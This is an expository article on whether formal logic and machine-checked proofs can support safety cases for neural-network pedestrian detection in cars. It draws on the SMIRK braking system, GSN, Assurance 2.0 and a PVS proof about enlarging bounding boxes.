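# Formal logic in safety arguments for learned perception in cars

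## Safety cases and learned perception in cars

Automatic emergency braking is a driver-assistance function that brakes a car when a collision is imminent. To brake for pedestrians, the car has to recognise them, usually with a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from training on example images. Before putting such a function on the road, a carmaker must argue that it is acceptably safe. Safety engineers call this argument, together with the tests, analyses and reviews behind it, a safety case. Since the early 1990s, some computer scientists have proposed writing safety cases wholly or partly in formal logic, so that a computer could check them the way it checks a mathematical proof. It is unclear what such a check would establish about a car that relies on a neural network.

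Automatic braking is now ordinary equipment, at least in the United States. Twenty manufacturers have kept a voluntary promise to fit it to nearly all vehicles up to 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) that they sell there, according to *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), a notice from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). Braking for pedestrians is harder to achieve. A 2024 federal rule requires it on new cars, but Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that the road-safety regulator has proposed moving the deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. The regulator's head explained that the technology had progressed less than expected.

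### From a camera frame to the brakes

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues built a pedestrian braking system called SMIRK and published it with its complete safety case in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), because researchers had no open system of this kind to study. SMIRK is small enough to follow from end to end. It runs only in a driving simulator, and the paper warns against ever using it in a real vehicle.

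The simulated car has a radar and a forward-facing camera, and SMIRK takes ten frames a second from the camera. When the radar detects an object ahead, a short conventional program computes the time to collision, which is the number of seconds until the car and the object meet if both keep their speed and direction. If that time is below four seconds, the program passes the newest camera frame to the pedestrian detector. The detector is a neural network that draws a box around anything it classifies as a pedestrian and gives the box a score. A score above 0.448 counts as a detection.

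A detection must pass two checks before SMIRK brakes. First, a second network, the anomaly detector, compresses the part of the image around the box and then rebuilds it. It can rebuild images like those it was trained on quite accurately, so SMIRK treats a large error as a sign that the image is unfamiliar and discards the detection. Then a set of handwritten rules rejects physically impossible detections, such as flying pedestrians. Borg and colleagues call these checks a safety cage. The more general term is monitor, which means a simpler component that checks the network's output or the vehicle's state and triggers a safe response. If the detection passes both checks, a brake manager applies full braking power. SMIRK decides only whether to brake, but a car that also steers would have a planner at this point, which uses the description of the surroundings to choose a path and a speed.

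In this chain, the perception component turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings. A misperception is any output that differs from what is really there. Two kinds matter for SMIRK. It can miss a pedestrian, which is likely to be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It can also brake for something that is not a pedestrian, which the team calls ghost braking. The team judged that this could also be fatal and that the driver could do almost nothing about it.

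Reducing one of these errors tends to increase the other. In the independent test, on frames with the pedestrian within 50 metres, the anomaly detector cut false detections from 178 to 21 but raised the number of frames with a missed pedestrian from 165 to 2,927, out of 92,592. That is 3.2%, below the 7% the team had allowed. But once SMIRK rejects an object, it keeps rejecting it regardless of later frames. A single wrong rejection can therefore prevent emergency braking for that pedestrian altogether, and the percentage of missed frames does not measure this risk.

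### Why the detector's behaviour comes from data

A conventional program for recognising pedestrians would contain rules about shapes, sizes and movements, and a reviewer could read them. SMIRK's detector instead contains about 7.5 million numbers, called parameters, which are arranged in 191 layers and get their values from training.

The team first needed images labelled with the right answers. Scripts moved eight human figures through 616 simulated scenarios each, varying speed, angle and distance. The simulator tracks which pixels belong to the pedestrian, so it could supply the correct box for every frame. With footage from real roads, people usually have to draw the boxes. In training, the network produces boxes for a small batch of frames, a loss function measures how far they are from the labels, and an algorithm shifts every parameter slightly to reduce the loss. SMIRK's detector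 went through its training images ten times. Those images showed only three of the eight figures because the team kept the other five for testing.

The network learned to detect pedestrians from example images, without being given a definition of a pedestrian. Because the simulated countryside is nearly empty, those images showed few other upright objects. The team had to add frames with a cylinder in them before the detector could tell people from simple shapes. Even then, in tests on shapes that were not in the training data, the detector alone still mistook some cones and spheres for pedestrians, cones about twice as often. In a handwritten program, an engineer would look for the faulty rule and correct it. The network has no such rule, so the remedy is different data or an extra check on the network's output. Engineers call such a network a black-box model because they can observe its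 outputs but cannot read its inner workings as reasons. They also have no full specification to check it against, meaning a precise statement of what it must do for every permitted image.

### What a safety case contains

The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (SCSC, 2021) defines an assurance case as a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a system will do what its makers intend when people use it for a stated purpose in a defined environment. When the argument is about safety, it is a safety case. It is built from claims, which are statements that are either true or false, such as "the detector misses the pedestrian in at most 7% of frames within 50 metres". Evidence is anything offered in support of a claim, such as a test result, an analysis, a review or a record.

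The defined environment for a driving function is called its operational design domain, or ODD. It consists of the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions the makers designed the function for. SMIRK's ODD covers only single-lane asphalt roads through open fields, in clear daytime weather with the sun overhead, at no more than 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who walks or runs in a straight line at constant speed. Even for this small ODD, the safety case for the perception component alone came to 34 items of documentation, data and test results.

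Engineers often draw such arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram language that came out of the University of York in the early 1990s. A claim appears as a "goal" in a rectangle. A "strategy" in a parallelogram explains how subgoals support the goal above them, and a "solution" in a circle points to an item of evidence. Part of SMIRK's argument, somewhat simplified, goes like this in words:

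- Goal: the perception component meets its safety requirements within the ODD.
- Strategy: argue separately about missed pedestrians and about ghost braking.
- Subgoal A: the component identifies the pedestrian in all valid scenarios once the time to collision is below four seconds.
- Subgoal B: the component rejects input that does not resemble its training data.
- Evidence for A: results on 208,884 test frames that played no part in training.
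- Evidence for B: the safety cage and the tests of it.

The diagram includes an assumption, which in GSN is a statement deliberately left without support. SMIRK's assumption is that the team defined the safety requirements correctly. Claims-Argument-Evidence (CAE), the other popular notation, uses different shapes but also links evidence to an overall claim.

In GSN, a line connecting subgoals to a goal represents the claim that the subgoals, if true, are enough to establish the goal. The notation does not test this claim. SCSC states explicitly that drawing an argument in GSN does not establish its truth.

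### Three things "formal" can mean

Proposals to make safety cases formal differ a good deal, partly because "formal" can mean any of three properties. Graydon distinguishes them in *Formal Assurance Arguments*, a sceptical survey of twenty papers on the idea.

An argument can be formal in the sense that it has a fixed syntax. GSN has rules about which shapes may connect to which, and no goal may support itself, directly or through others. Software can enforce these rules, but they barely constrain the text inside the shapes, so a diagram can pass even if its text has nothing to do with safety.

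An argument can also be formal in using symbols in place of sentences. The gain is precision, and subgoal A is a good candidate for it. Let $s$ range over the valid scenarios, let $F(s)$ be the frames of $s$ in which the time to collision is below four seconds, and let $D(f)$ mean that the component identifies the pedestrian in frame $f$. Then "identifies the pedestrian in all valid scenarios" could mean

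$$\forall s\;\exists f\in F(s):\; D(f)$$

so that one hit per scenario is enough, or

$$\forall s\;\forall f\in F(s):\; D(f)$$

so that a single missed frame makes the claim false. The English fits both. SMIRK's own targets tolerate missed frames, so its authors cannot have intended the strict reading. The lenient reading is too weak to guarantee braking, given that one rejected frame can rule out braking for good. Someone writing the formula has to notice this and decide, whereas someone writing the sentence can miss it.

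Finally, an argument can be formal in the sense that it is deductive. In a deductive step, the conclusion must be true if the premises, the statements the argument relies on without deriving them, are true. In an inductive step, true premises make the conclusion likely, but it can still be false. Graydon gives an example that occurs in most safety cases: the team searched for hazards adequately and has dealt with every hazard it found, so it has dealt with all hazards. An accident caused by a hazard nobody thought of would show that the conclusion is false, even though both premises are true. Changing the first premise to "the team found all hazards" makes the argument deductive, but it moves the doubt to that premise without reducing it.

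The same goes for SMIRK's test results. "The detector did well on the test frames, so it will do well throughout the ODD" is an inductive argument. Adding the premise that the test frames represent the ODD in every respect that matters makes it nearly deductive, but someone then has to defend that premise. This may still be progress, since a stated premise is easier to challenge than an unstated one. The computer scientists John Rushby and Robin Bloomfield have developed a method that aims to make as many steps as possible deductive.

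These three properties do not always occur together. A deductive argument can be written in plain English, and an argument drawn as a diagram with strict syntax can be inductive at every step. A computer can check an argument as it would a proof only if the argument is both symbolic and deductive.

### Valid arguments with false premises

Logicians call an argument valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not these are true. They call it sound if it is valid and its premises are true as well. Consider this argument about SMIRK:

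1. Whenever the car is about to hit a pedestrian, the system starts braking in the first frame in which the time to collision is below four seconds.
2. Whenever the system starts braking in that frame, the car stops before it reaches the pedestrian.
3. Therefore, whenever the car is about to hit a pedestrian, it stops before it reaches the pedestrian.

The argument is valid, so any proof checker would accept it, but it is unsound because premise 2 is false. Borg and colleagues ran 25 simulated scenarios with a pedestrian on a collision course. The system braked at the first possible frame in all of them, but in two the car still hit the pedestrian. One pedestrian started 20 metres ahead and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, which had barely slowed when it hit them. The other started 15 metres ahead, and the car had slowed from 11 to about 3 metres per second when it hit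 them. Both pedestrians were so close that the car had only roughly a second to brake. The tests were consistent with premise 1, but they covered only 25 of 2,430 possible combinations of test conditions, so they give it inductive support only.

An ambiguous word can also hide a false premise. Graydon shows this with a small program in the logic language Prolog. It contains the facts that Desert Bank is a bank and that banks are next to rivers, and it validly derives that Desert Bank is next to a river. A human reader immediately sees that Desert Bank is a financial institution, but the program uses the same symbol, "bank", for both meanings and has no information about what the symbol means.

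This kind of slip is easy to make with learned perception. In the tests of SMIRK's detector, a "false positive" includes any frame in which the predicted box and the correct box share less than half of the total area they cover, even though the box may contain a real pedestrian and the car may be right to brake. To most people in a safety meeting, a false positive means that the car brakes for nothing. Borg and colleagues found the difference confusing enough in their own project that they reserved "false positive" for the detector and "ghost braking" for the car. A proof that used one symbol for both would pass its check but could still be wrong about how often the car brakes for no reason.

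No part malfunctioned in the two simulated collisions. In automotive engineering, functional safety is the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions, such as a failed sensor or a software fault. Safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF, is the absence of unreasonable risk from a system whose parts all work as built. A network that overlooks a distant child because the child fills only a few pixels is a SOTIF problem. A safety argument about learned perception therefore needs premises about how well the network's output matches what is on the road, in addition to the premise that the computer runs the network correctly.

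A proof shows that a conclusion follows from its premises, but the premises themselves have to come from testing, analysis and judgement. For a car with learned perception, they include claims that the detector finds pedestrians often enough, that the test images resemble the road, and that the operational design domain (ODD) describes where people will really drive. Formal logic can therefore help show that the car is safe only to the extent that people can support these premises.

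## Reading a safety argument as a logical proof

John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, wants software to check that a safety case's conclusion follows from its premises, and people to judge whether the premises are true. Because real safety cases are large, Rushby (2010), in *Formalism in Safety Cases*, asked how confident anyone could be that a human reviewer would notice a slight change that made a sound case unsound. He argued that the inferences in a safety case are numerous but simple, which suits them to a theorem prover, a program that constructs and checks proofs. He formalised a small argument about three hazards, which the safety researcher Michael Holloway had examined earlier, and a prover checked it in seconds.

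### Doubts about logic and doubts about the world

Rushby (2013), in *Logic and Epistemology in Safety Cases*, distinguishes logic doubt, which is about whether the conclusion follows from what the developers believe about the system, from epistemic doubt, which is about whether those beliefs are true and complete. To illustrate, he cites a computer-checked proof of the ontological argument, a medieval argument for the existence of God. The proof is formally correct, but most readers will respond by closely examining its premises and the exact meaning of its conclusion. Rushby wants safety assessors to spend their time the same way.

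Much of a safety case has no formal derivation. For those parts, Rushby would allow a proof rule that amounts to "because an expert says so", with the expert's reasons attached as a comment. An assessor could then remove an assumption and see which proofs fail. For SMIRK, removing the assumption that the test frames represent the ODD would make the proof of the claim about missed pedestrians fail, but not the proof that the brake manager applies full braking power whenever it receives a confirmed detection.

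Rushby (2015), in *On the Interpretation Of Assurance Case Arguments*, distinguishes evidential steps, which lead from evidence to a claim, from reasoning steps, which lead from claims to a further claim. People assess an evidential step by asking how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true, and how likely if it were false. Once the evidence crosses a threshold, they accept the claim and use it as a premise in the reasoning steps, which have to be deductive. The argument as a whole is still inductive, as Rushby acknowledges, but all the uncertainty is in the evidential steps.

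Suppose the assessors accept, based on SMIRK's frame tests, that the component misses the pedestrian in at most 7% of frames within 50 metres. That claim is then treated as true in the proof, just as a fact of arithmetic would be. Readers of the proof cannot tell whether the evidence barely crossed the threshold or far exceeded it, which is one reason other researchers also try to calculate confidence.

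One of Rushby's two reasons for keeping inductive steps out of the interior of the argument is practical. Nobody can take in a large safety case at once, so reviewers have to check it one step at a time. They can check a deductive step by confirming that the subclaims imply the claim, and that each claim has the same meaning in the step that establishes it and the step that uses it. An inductive step leaves a gap between the subclaims and the claim. To accept the step, reviewers must believe either that the gap is negligible, in which case the developers could have called the step deductive, or that another part of the case covers it, in which case reviewers cannot check the step on its own.

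His other reason is that nobody can measure the gap. Take a step in which the subclaims $p_1,\dots,p_n$ merely suggest the claim $c$. Some missing claim $a$ would make it deductive:

$$(a\wedge p_1\wedge\dots\wedge p_n)\Rightarrow c$$

If nobody can imagine such an $a$, the step is a fallacy. If the developers know anything about $a$, they should add it to the argument. If they know nothing about it, they cannot estimate how much doubt it leaves.

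This seems too quick, because developers often know what kind of claim is missing without knowing whether it is true. As with Graydon's hazard example, they can write the claim down as a premise and still not know how likely it is, though someone now has to take responsibility for it.

### The five building blocks of Assurance 2.0

Rushby and Robin Bloomfield, of City, University of London, developed these ideas into a method they call Assurance 2.0. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, restrict arguments to five kinds of step, or building blocks, so that developers have fewer choices to make and fewer ways to go wrong. SMIRK's makers did not use the method, but parts of their argument would fit it roughly like this:

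| Block | What the step does | Example from SMIRK | What someone must also establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Makes a vague claim precise | "Detects pedestrians well enough" becomes "misses the pedestrian in at most 7% of frames within 50 metres" | 7% is low enough for safe braking |
| Substitution | Replaces a claim with one about a different object or property | A claim about the whole ODD becomes a claim about the test frames | The test frames represent the ODD |
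| Decomposition | Splits a claim into parts | Safety splits into missed pedestrians and ghost braking | The parts cover everything |
| Calculation | Computes a value from other values | 2,927 missed frames out of 92,592 make 3.2% | This is the right formula for the claim |
| Evidence incorporation | Connects evidence to a claim about what it shows | The test log supports "the component missed the pedestrian in 2,927 frames" | The log comes from the right version of the software |

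The last column contains what Bloomfield and Rushby call side-claims. If $W$ is the side-claim, $S_1,\dots,S_n$ are the subclaims and $C$ is the parent claim, then Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, express the step as

$$W\Rightarrow\big((S_1\wedge\dots\wedge S_n)\Rightarrow C\big)$$

which is logically equivalent to

$$(W\wedge S_1\wedge\dots\wedge S_n)\Rightarrow C$$

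In logic, a side-claim is one more premise. The diagram shows it separately because it justifies the step, by giving the reason the subclaims are enough. Early in development, there may be no such reason yet. The 2020 manifesto suggests that developers then add a side-claim reading "something missing here" and leave it in the diagram without support as a reminder.

Evidence usually becomes useful in two steps. The first establishes a claim about something measured, and the second, normally a substitution, replaces it with a claim about something the developers need to know. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the difference with a problem from the Second World War. The US Army Air Force counted bullet holes in returning planes and found 1.73 per square foot on the fuselage but only 1.11 on the engines. Because the counts came only from planes that had survived, they measured how much damage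 each part could take without bringing the plane down, and did not show that the fuselage needed armour most. The statistician Abraham Wald advised putting the armour where there were no holes. A team that tested a pedestrian detector only on frames in which the radar had already found an object would have a similar problem, because it would learn nothing about pedestrians the radar had missed.

### Why software can check validity without reading the claims

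Claims in Assurance 2.0 are usually in ordinary English, but the steps between them have to be deductive. Bloomfield and Rushby call this natural language deductivism. Its premises are plausible rather than certain, so its conclusions are also only plausible. Difficult mathematics stays outside the argument. For example, if engineers prove that the brake manager's code meets its specification, the safety case contains the claim "the code satisfies the specification" and cites the proof as evidence. Within the argument, each claim is an indivisible unit, and each step has the form "if all these claims are true, so is that one".

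Checking an argument of this form takes hardly any logic. The checker starts with a list of the stated assumptions and the claims that rest directly on evidence, and treats them all as true. Whenever a step's subclaims and side-claim are all on the list, the checker adds the step's parent claim. This process always reaches the top if the diagram is connected, has a single top claim, ends only in evidence or assumptions, and contains no circles. Software can therefore establish validity from the shape of the diagram alone. Because this check ignores what the claims mean, it would also pass a diagram in which "the car is yellow" supports "the car brakes in time".

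People must judge whether the reasoning is sound. The software that Bloomfield and Rushby helped develop treats every reasoning step as sound until a reviewer attaches an objection, which they call a defeater. The whole case is acceptable only if it is indefeasible, meaning that the developers have searched for doubts so thoroughly that they are confident no remaining doubt would change the decision. Some doubts may remain if someone has examined them and decided to accept them.

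This standard is hard to meet even for conventional software. Bloomfield and Rushby write that justified confidence requires near-complete understanding of how a system works. They mainly address systems such as flight control and leave machine learning to other papers. Nobody understands the 7.5 million parameters in SMIRK's detector that well.

### What "all hazards are identified" has to carry

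Arguing over hazards is one of the most common ways to build a safety case, and it shows how much can rest on one side-claim. Let $C$ be the claim that SMIRK is acceptably safe within its ODD, and decompose it like this:

- $S_1$: the risk from missed pedestrians is acceptably low.
- $S_2$: the risk from ghost braking is acceptably low.
- $W$: SMIRK has no other hazards, and if each of these two risks is acceptable, so is their combination.

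$S_1$, $S_2$ and $W$ together entail $C$, but $S_1$ and $S_2$ alone do not. When a car brakes hard for a real pedestrian, the car behind may run into it, which is a hazard involving neither a missed pedestrian nor ghost braking. SMIRK's ODD rules this out by allowing no other traffic, so $W$ may be true there. If the developers extended the ODD to a busy road and kept the rest of the argument, $W$ would be false, and $S_1$ and $S_2$ could both be true while $C$ was false. A checker would still pass the argument because its form would be the same.

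The hazards can also interact. SMIRK's anomaly detector reduces false detections but makes the system miss more pedestrians. Suppose one team measures missed pedestrians with the detector switched off, and another measures ghost braking with it switched on. Both teams might report good results, but no single car would achieve both results. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore require the side-claim to cover the hazards in combination as well as individually.

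They suggest supporting $W$ with evidence that the developers diligently used a well-accepted method of hazard analysis. This evidence measures how the developers searched for hazards. The useful claim is that there were no others to find, and a diligent search makes this likely at best. Graydon found the same inductive inference in most safety cases, and here it is used to support a side-claim. Rushby already suspected in 2013 that it would be much harder to show that a team's knowledge is complete than to show that it is correct.

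Learned perception makes the search harder because an analyst cannot read a network's parameters and list the objects it will misclassify as people. Borg and colleagues learned about the cones only by testing.

### An application to a self-driving system

*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to AV2.0, a driving system from the British company Wayve, where one author works. In AV2.0, a single neural network performs all the driving tasks. There is no separate perception component, so a safety case cannot contain separate claims about perception and planning.

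The argument's top claim is that the vehicle is acceptably safe. A substitution replaces this with the claim that the vehicle meets all its requirements, and a side-claim states that those requirements are complete and correct. The argument then splits in three stages. The first gives three phases, which are setting requirements, testing, and monitoring after release. The second divides these phases into fifteen activities, such as test planning, based on international standards. The third divides each activity into five factors from manufacturing quality control: people, machines, materials, methods and environment. Each factor needs one subcase for the evidence and another for the quality of that evidence, which makes at least 150 subcases. Because a diagram of this size would be hard to draw by hand, the team recorded the argument in fifteen spreadsheets, and a future tool is supposed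 to generate the diagram from them.

The paper presents three of the spreadsheets. The one on testing staff lists the CVs of the people responsible for test planning as evidence that they are suitable, and a report on their qualifications and experience as support for the CVs. The one on requirements lists requirements documents, review reports, and a report that scores the training and test data. The one on monitoring lists documented procedures and audits of them. None of this is evidence of how well AV2.0 drives.

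Chen and colleagues argue that their decomposition makes the safety case complete. It may well cover every development activity without covering every hazard on the road. Well-qualified people can follow audited procedures and still train a network that overlooks some pedestrians. Deducing the vehicle's safety from the process requires the side-claim that the requirements are complete and correct, and convincing evidence that the network meets them. Chen and colleagues concede that their present criteria for judging evidence are qualitative and insufficient for complex evidence.

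### Would a proof checker find the mistakes people make?

Machine checking is worth doing only if safety arguments contain mistakes that a machine can find. Graydon surveyed twenty proposals for formal assurance arguments in 2015 and found that none offered substantial evidence of a benefit. Eleven proposed putting at least part of an argument's content into symbolic, deductive logic. Only one of the eleven tried to show that there was a problem for a checker to solve, citing Greenwell and colleagues' review of three real safety arguments. Rushby had also cited flaws found by Greenwell's group when he argued for formalisation.

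Graydon went back to that review and looked at what the flaws were. There were 45, of seven kinds:

| Kind of fallacy | Instances |
|---|---|
| Using the wrong reasons | 16 |
| Ambiguous language | 10 |
| Leaving out key evidence | 5 |
| Red herring | 5 |
| Hasty generalisation | 4 |
| Drawing the wrong conclusion | 3 |
| Assuming that the whole has the properties of its parts | 2 |

None of these is strictly a formal fallacy, meaning one that would still be visible if every term were replaced with a meaningless symbol. A checker can catch a formal fallacy, such as using an argument's conclusion as a premise, but it can miss a hasty generalisation. For example, if an engineer infers from tests with five simulated figures that a detector recognises all pedestrians, a checker would reject the bare inference. The engineer can get it accepted by adding a rule that whatever holds for these five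 figures holds for everyone. The argument then passes because the checker cannot detect that the rule is false, and Graydon's proof about Desert Bank passes for the same reason.

Formalising also has drawbacks. In several of the proposals, engineers would first write the argument in words and then translate it, which takes time. The translated argument is also harder to read for managers, mechanical engineers and assessors, many of whom never learned formal logic. They use the safety case to decide whether a change to the system is acceptable. If they misunderstand it and make more safety-related errors than the checker finds, formalisation could make the system less safe. In one of the projects Graydon surveyed, some industrial partners saw no use for the formal part and wanted to go straight to the informal one.

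Graydon also doubts that experts can leave the formal part to the machine and review only the rest. For example, a formal premise might give a program's execution time, measured on the false assumption that nothing interrupts the program. To see that this matters, a reviewer has to know how the argument uses the number. Rushby's procedure includes such a check, since reviewers must confirm that a claim means the same thing wherever it appears. But people have to do this check, so the procedure saves less expert time than Rushby hoped in 2010.

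Assurance 2.0 avoids some of these drawbacks. Managers can read English claims, and the restricted set of blocks leaves little room for formal fallacies. But the machine check contributes very little, so most of the benefit would have to come from the side-claims. The engineer with five simulated figures would have to write "these five figures represent all pedestrians", and a colleague could object. This seems to me the strongest argument for the method, but it depends on a prediction about how engineers and reviewers behave.

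Rushby answers the objection that deductive steps are hard to construct by arguing that assurance itself is hard, so inductive steps only appear to simplify it. Developers can also choose their intermediate claims, much as mathematicians choose lemmas, and a good choice can make a deductive argument manageable. He agrees that only experiments can settle whether this works, and Graydon credits him as the only author in the survey to treat the benefit as a hypothesis.

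Graydon sketched several such experiments. In one, some volunteers would check an argument for informal fallacies only, while others would check for formal ones too. The researchers would compare how long the volunteers took and count the formal fallacies they missed. In another, readers from different professions would work with formal and informal versions of the same argument, and the researchers would measure their speed and comprehension. Later work on Assurance 2.0 does not include these measurements. Bloomfield and Rushby report "some success" in training engineers and managers but give no figures, and Chen and colleagues did not compare their framework with another method.

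### Cheaper proofs and unchanged premises

Proving properties of real software used to take years of expert effort, but since Graydon wrote, language models have made formal proofs far less work to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) gives the length of those proofs as 180 million lines. Claude had already translated the 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check, a task on which mathematicians had begun a multi-year effort in 2024. Udinmwen's *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (2026) reports that Claude's translation took 11 days and 13 million lines.

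Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains that language models' mistakes hardly matter for proofs because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model tries again. The checker validates only the derivation, not the choice of statement to prove or the assumptions behind it. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the library proofs concern 239 specified entry points, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Engineers still have to check whether a real computer behaves like that processor model.

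A mistake in the statement itself can be hard to spot. The cryptography company Succinct used Claude to verify the mathematics of one of its papers. *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that this took one to two times as much effort as writing the paper, and the work uncovered a real bug. But an error in the trusted base, the part the checker takes as given, had weakened one of the theorems. Claude proved the stronger version anyway. The team found most of the problems only after building a tool that helped people audit the formal text.

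Translating a safety case into logic is riskier than proving a theorem, because no checker can compare an English sentence with a formula. Bloomfield and Rushby have taken part in experiments in which language models such as ChatGPT turn claims into triplets of object, property and environment, which other software then analyses. This could reveal that a subclaim about clear daylight is being used to support a claim about all weather. But if the model used the same symbol for a "false positive" in the detector and in the car as a whole, the proof would still pass, so people would have to compare the formulas with the sentences.

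Easily produced proofs would help most with the conventional code in a car like SMIRK's. Engineers can specify exactly how the program should compute the time to collision and when the brake manager should brake, and a language model could then prove that the code complies. Such a proof would be strong evidence for those parts of the safety case. The detector has no comparable specification. A language model can quickly derive consequences from the premise that the test frames represent the ODD, but checking that premise requires data from the roads where people will drive.

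## A machine-checked safety argument for a pedestrian detector

Assurance 2.0 treats each claim as an indivisible unit, so its checker does not analyze what the claims mean. *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (Cheng, Schuster and Burton, 2021) translates the claims themselves into logical formulas. It does this for a short safety argument about a pedestrian detector and uses PVS, a theorem prover that Rushby helped develop, to check the proof. The argument addresses cases where the network finds the pedestrian but draws the bounding box too small or slightly in the wrong place. It needs only four premises, so a reader can follow all of it and ask whether each premise could be true of a real detector.

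### Why a better overlap score can be less safe

Developers usually measure how well a box fits by its intersection over union (IoU). This is the area that the predicted box $P$ and the labelled box $L$ share, divided by the total area they cover:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(P,L)=\frac{\mathrm{area}(P\cap L)}{\mathrm{area}(P\cup L)}$$

The score is 0 if the boxes do not overlap and 1 if they are identical. SMIRK's tests used this score with a cut-off of 0.5.

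Suppose the labelled box around a pedestrian is 40 pixels wide and 100 pixels high. One detector draws a box that has the right height but covers only 30 of the 40 pixels in width, so its IoU is 3,000/4,000, or 0.75. Another draws a box 80 pixels wide and 120 high that contains the whole label, and its IoU is 4,000/9,600, or about 0.42. If the planner treats everything outside the box as free road, the second box is safe, but the first could let the car hit the part of the pedestrian that sticks out. Yet SMIRK's rule would count the first as a correct detection and the second as a false positive. Cheng and colleagues make the same point with drawings and conclude that IoU has no direct correlation with safety.

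A predicted box can score well without touching the object, because a rectangle around an irregular shape also contains background. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) gives an example in which the predicted box overlaps the reference box enough to pass a cut-off of 0.3 but misses the object.

Cheng and colleagues therefore define a detection as safe if the predicted box contains the labelled box. Whether this definition is right depends on the rest of the car. It suits a planner that never enters a box and keeps no extra distance from it, but a slightly small box could be acceptable for a planner with a safety buffer. The definition also covers only position in the image, which does not give the distance to the pedestrian. Even a correct box can come too late, as in SMIRK's two simulated collisions.

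### Enlarging every box

The team adds a post-processor, a small program that enlarges every box the network predicts, instead of retraining the network. To decide how much to enlarge the boxes, developers find each predicted box in the training images that fails to cover its label and measure how far they would have to stretch its width and height. In the paper's example of three boxes, one needs 1.9 times its width, another needs 1.8 times its width and 1.2 times its height, and the last already covers its label. The post-processor takes the largest ratio in each direction, so in use it multiplies the width of every box by 1.9 and the height by 1.2.

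These figures come from a drawn example, and the paper reports no experiment with a trained network. The ratios leave out any pedestrian for whom the network draws no box, because the procedure then has no box to stretch.

### The argument in symbols

Cheng and colleagues first drew the argument in GSN, with two items supporting the goal:

- E1: The training data is a faithful approximation of the ODD.
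- E2: On the training data, the enlarged box always covers the label of the pedestrian.
- G1: In the ODD, the enlarged box always covers the pedestrian.

In words, this sounds complete. To translate it, let $\mathrm{Train}(d)$ mean that image $d$ is in the training set and $\mathrm{ODD}(d)$ that it is an image from the ODD. $\mathrm{DNN}(d)$ is the network's box for the image, $\mathrm{label}(d)$ is the labelled box, and $\mathrm{truth}(d)$ is the box that the pedestrian really occupies. $\mathrm{Enl}$ is the post-processor. Then E2 and G1 become

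$$\text{E2:}\quad \forall d:\ \mathrm{Train}(d)\rightarrow \mathrm{Cover}\big(\mathrm{Enl}(\mathrm{DNN}(d)),\ \mathrm{label}(d)\big)$$

$$\text{G1:}\quad \forall d:\ \mathrm{ODD}(d)\rightarrow \mathrm{Cover}\big(\mathrm{Enl}(\mathrm{DNN}(d)),\ \mathrm{truth}(d)\big)$$

"Faithful approximation" is harder to translate. The team chose this:

$$\text{E1:}\quad \forall B,F_1,F_2:\ \big[\forall d:\ \mathrm{Train}(d)\rightarrow B(F_1(\mathrm{DNN}(d)),F_2(d))\big]\rightarrow\big[\forall d:\ \mathrm{ODD}(d)\rightarrow B(F_1(\mathrm{DNN}(d)),F_2(d))\big]$$

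Here $B$ is any relation between two boxes, such as "covers". $F_1$ is any function that turns one box into another, such as the enlargement, and $F_2$ is any function that assigns a box to an image, such as the label. The condition is that if a relation between the network's processed output and some box belonging to the image holds on all training images, it holds on all images in the ODD. Cheng and colleagues call this condition extremely strong and say they chose it to keep the example easy to understand. They mention a bound on the error rate as another possible reading.

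Even though E1 is strong, E1 and E2 do not imply G1. For example, an ODD might contain a single image that is also in the training set, which makes E1 trivially true. If the person who labelled the image drew the box too tightly and cut off the pedestrian's outstretched arm, the enlarged box might cover the label, making E2 true, but leave out the hand, making G1 false.

So the argument needs a premise about the labels. It also needs a fact about containment that people take for granted but a prover does not have:

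$$\text{E3:}\quad \forall d:\ \mathrm{Train}(d)\rightarrow \mathrm{Cover}\big(\mathrm{label}(d),\ \mathrm{truth}(d)\big)$$

$$\text{E4:}\quad \forall X,Y,Z:\ \big(\mathrm{Cover}(X,Y)\wedge \mathrm{Cover}(Y,Z)\big)\rightarrow \mathrm{Cover}(X,Z)$$

E3 means that each label in the training set contains the real pedestrian, and E4 means that if $X$ covers $Y$ and $Y$ covers $Z$, then $X$ covers $Z$.

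### The proof, line by line

With all four premises, the proof is short:

1. Take any training image and call it $d_1$.
2. By E2, the enlarged box in $d_1$ covers the label.
3. By E3, the label in $d_1$ covers the pedestrian.
4. By E4, with the enlarged box as $X$, the label as $Y$ and the pedestrian's true box as $Z$, the enlarged box in $d_1$ covers the pedestrian.
5. Since $d_1$ could be any training image, the enlarged box covers the pedestrian in all of them. The paper calls this intermediate result E5.
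6. In E1, let $B$ be "covers", $F_1$ the enlargement and $F_2$ the true position. E1 then becomes: if E5 is true, G1 is true.
7. By lines 5 and 6, G1 is true.

The team guided PVS through most of the proof of E5, choosing the image and the three boxes by hand. For the step from E5 to G1, they only had to cite E1 and E5, and an automatic command completed the proof.

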